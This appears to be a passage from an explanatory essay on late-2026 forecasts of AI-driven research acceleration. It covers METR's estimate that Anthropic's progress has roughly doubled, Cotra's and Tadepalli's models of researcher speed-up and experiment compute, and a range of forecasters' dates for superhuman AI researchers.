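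Much of this uncertainty exists because outsiders are estimating things that AI companies could look up. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went into research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Several years of those figures would replace the weakest numbers in the estimates of σ and r. Companies already publish some measures of how much research they have automated, but they choose what to report. Chan and colleagues also found that existing laws don't adequately cover AI used inside companies.

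To answer Davidson's question, which needs a different measurement, a company would have to train a model with its newest methods but only as much computing as it used a year earlier. It would then have to publish how much better that model did than one trained with the old methods. This would cost less than training another of its largest models, and would show directly how much of the gain remains without larger computers.

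Records of past behavior may still not be enough, because companies have nearly always increased staff, computing and model size together. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. A company could, for example, give some research teams ten times as many AI researchers but no extra chips, and others ten times as many chips, then compare how much each team improves the same model over six months. If the teams with only extra researchers hardly did better than before, a software feedback loop would probably stall for lack of computing. If they did nearly as well as the teams with extra chips, the case for an explosion on fixed hardware would be much stronger.

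## What today's forecasts assume, and the dates that follow

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, examine its internal data for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Several forecasters changed their dates within days, mostly because of that estimate.

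### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also considered other evidence, judges that the pace has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true increase were 1.3-fold or threefold.

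Much of the acceleration is in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

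The result also depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

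A jump of this size has happened before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the industry's best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). AI was doing little of the research then. A new training method can evidently almost double the pace of progress without starting a runaway, so the cause of the latest doubling matters.

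METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. Its researchers saw how much computing Anthropic used for training, how efficient its methods had become, how many people it employed and how much it spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees, who described AI mainly as an assistant, not as a researcher working alone. They tentatively conclude that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

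Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani add that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

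### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from effective compute. If training runs kept growing at the usual rate, better methods have to account for the whole increase. Suppose they normally supply two-thirds of progress. They now have to arrive m times as fast, where

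1/3 + (2/3 × m) = 2

so m is 2.5.

Cotra assumes that researchers and computing for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so progress grows with the square root of each. If the computing for experiments stayed on trend, the researchers had to work

2.5^2 = 6.25

times as fast. Other reasonable inputs give her a range of roughly 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. It is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside. The square-root rule sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates, so this step is uncertain too.

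Cotra found that 10 was surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals is different from speeding up a company. *My picture of the present in AI* used an earlier and much lower estimate, that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast. By the same kind of calculation, it concluded that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

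### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its forecasts use a simulation in which effective compute determines how well AI can write code and choose experiments. Better AI speeds up research, as in Davidson's model. But Davidson began with a guess, based partly on the brain, about how much computing full automation would need. The AI Futures Project uses other methods to estimate how far AI is from full automation.

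Its forecasts distinguish three milestones. The first is an automated coder, good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. An AI could reach either of the first two milestones and still be poor at work outside AI research.

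To find the effective compute needed for the first, the group originally used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. In August 2026 they added two more methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for the simplest version of the second were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The wait is then

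log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

which gives May 2028. Apart from the inputs, this is Moravec's formula of 1998. The speed-up from AI has taken the place of computing power, and the 20 has taken the place of the brain.

The required speed-up of 20 is easier to defend than an estimate based on the brain, since it describes how useful a tool has to be before a company stops needing people. The current speed-up is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR experiment with programmers, and using it would move the date to the spring of 2030. If the Slack polls are right, AI had already reached a speed-up of 12 by October, less than one doubling short of 20.

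The three authors' full forecasts also drew on the other methods and further judgments about the model. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They were very unsure. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

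### What changed in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One gets about the same by crediting AI with 80% of the increase METR measured:

1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72

Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model's probability of so large an effect by November 2026 was less than 4%.

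All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

They checked the date for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

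| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in benchmark scores speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster employees say they work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

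The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of these methods rely on data from the same company over the same few months. For the last row, the group ran its existing model many times and threw out every run that failed to reproduce the 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 would survive. The surviving runs are the ones to trust if the model had the right structure and the real value fell near one end of its range, but if the model was missing something, they may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. The group looked for a mistake in the model but calls that analysis highly preliminary.

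They also tried keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May as well, which made the forecast later. Those two figures can illustrate what "extending the trend" involves. The extra progress due to AI rose from 0.2 to 0.7 of the normal rate in six months, so it doubled about every 3.3 months. If it continued to do so, AI progress would be ten times its old pace after

log2(9 ÷ 0.7) × 3.3 months = 12 months

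which is about November 2027. If METR's evidence overstates AI's contribution by a factor of two in both months, that adds one doubling and moves the date by only 3.3 months. If the doubling time is really a year, the date moves to the middle of 2030. The disputed 80% therefore matters much less than whether the growth continues, and two points are a very weak basis for expecting it to.

Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected METR's result months earlier, but is still a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, with nobody trying to slow things down, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

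### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about the economics of AI, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he explains why he changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not in computing for experiments. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a sensible company will give its researchers more chips to test their ideas. Crediting almost all the acceleration to AI requires assuming that Anthropic did not give its researchers more chips.

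Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the computing for experiments, relative to its old trend, speeds up progress in methods by 2^0.45, or 1.37 times. If methods supply two-thirds of all progress, the overall pace rises to

1/3 + (2/3 × 1.37) = 1.24

times the old one, which agrees with Tadepalli's figure. That alone doesn't explain a doubling. But it greatly reduces how much AI has to have done. With computing on trend, researchers would need to work 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress in this model, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With twice the computing, they would need to work only 3.0 times as fast.

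In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli let computing for experiments grow in proportion to AI's help, and AI's share of the acceleration fell from METR's 80% to less than half. The difference is important for a forecast because a software feedback loop would not need new hardware. This holds even though one could argue that AI caused the whole increase, since it was the reason for buying the extra chips. Those chips have to come from a supplier or be diverted from the company's customers and training runs, and the company can't keep diverting chips forever.

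Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its computing for experiments has grown, so Tadepalli's percentage is as impossible to check as METR's.

Tadepalli also doubts the polls. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing for experiments, or firing 98% of its researchers, to giving up AI. Tadepalli suspects that few of its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Those answers imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

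The 1.3 figure is relative to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever help that model gave. It also comes from another company. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with 12, and OpenAI's question was better, because people find it easier to exaggerate their productivity than to say they would give up half their colleagues. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is above 1.3, but not by much.

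### Work that gives no quick answer

Tadepalli's other main objection would stand even if METR were right about everything, because METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as more of the same research. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this, because they think progress at that stage will depend on data about other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but doesn't commit himself to it, and he points out that METR's findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who holds it.

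In AI research, a system can produce its own data by testing ideas and getting a score, often within hours. A system learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty gets its results months or years later, if anyone records them, and many other things will have affected the outcome. More chips or a better learning program would not make those results come sooner.

The central question is how much of this data a system would need. People become good doctors and managers after seeing far fewer examples than AI systems are given, which shows that learning from little data is possible. If automated researchers find a method that learns as efficiently, the data shortage may end soon after they arrive. AI systems also collect data from more than a billion users. If the researchers don't find such a method quickly, companies will have to gather experience one occupation at a time, and AI could be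 superhuman at AI research for years while remaining mediocre elsewhere. METR saw no sign that a lack of data would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it was measuring progress on well-specified tasks, where data is least likely to run short.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters are already overestimating AI on messier work. He compares benchmark trends with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the "AI 2027" scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and people may give AI harder tasks as it improves. But using benchmarks to predict when companies will stop needing researchers requires assuming that AI improves at a similar rate on benchmarks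 and real work, and these records suggest that it hasn't.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, giving a median of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil has argued in the past that automating research isn't enough, because researchers need computing for experiments and most of the economy consists of other work. Yet he also put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, because the two dates are for different events and each side gives the other's scenario a substantial chance.

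In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, because they have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. A hospital, for example, may need new rules on liability before it lets software make a diagnosis. This could be entirely right even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived next year, but AI might then take over more of the work of adapting, which would weaken their argument.

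### Dates for different events

None of these forecasts depends on how much computing the brain does, so a tenfold error in that estimate would change none of the dates below. Even Cotra, whose 2020 report relied on biological anchors, doesn't need them in her November 2026 essay. Forecasters now start from what existing AI systems can do and how much they speed up research, then extend the trend to the point where companies would no longer need people. One advantage is that new data can prove these forecasts wrong within months, as it did in November. Computing still matters because researchers need it for training and experiments.

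| Forecaster, late 2026 | What limits progress | What the forecast is of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | how good AI is at research | AI better than the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | the same, with no long delay for other fields | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Cotra | research labor, if its speed-up keeps compounding | superintelligence | within a year, by what she calls a naive extrapolation |
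| Mowshowitz | no single limit named | AI better than the best human AI researchers | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli | computing for experiments, and possibly data from other fields | superintelligence | unlikely in 2027; no median given |
| Erdil | computing for experiments, and work outside research | full automation | median 2040 |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | how quickly people and organizations change | AI's effects on society | no date given |
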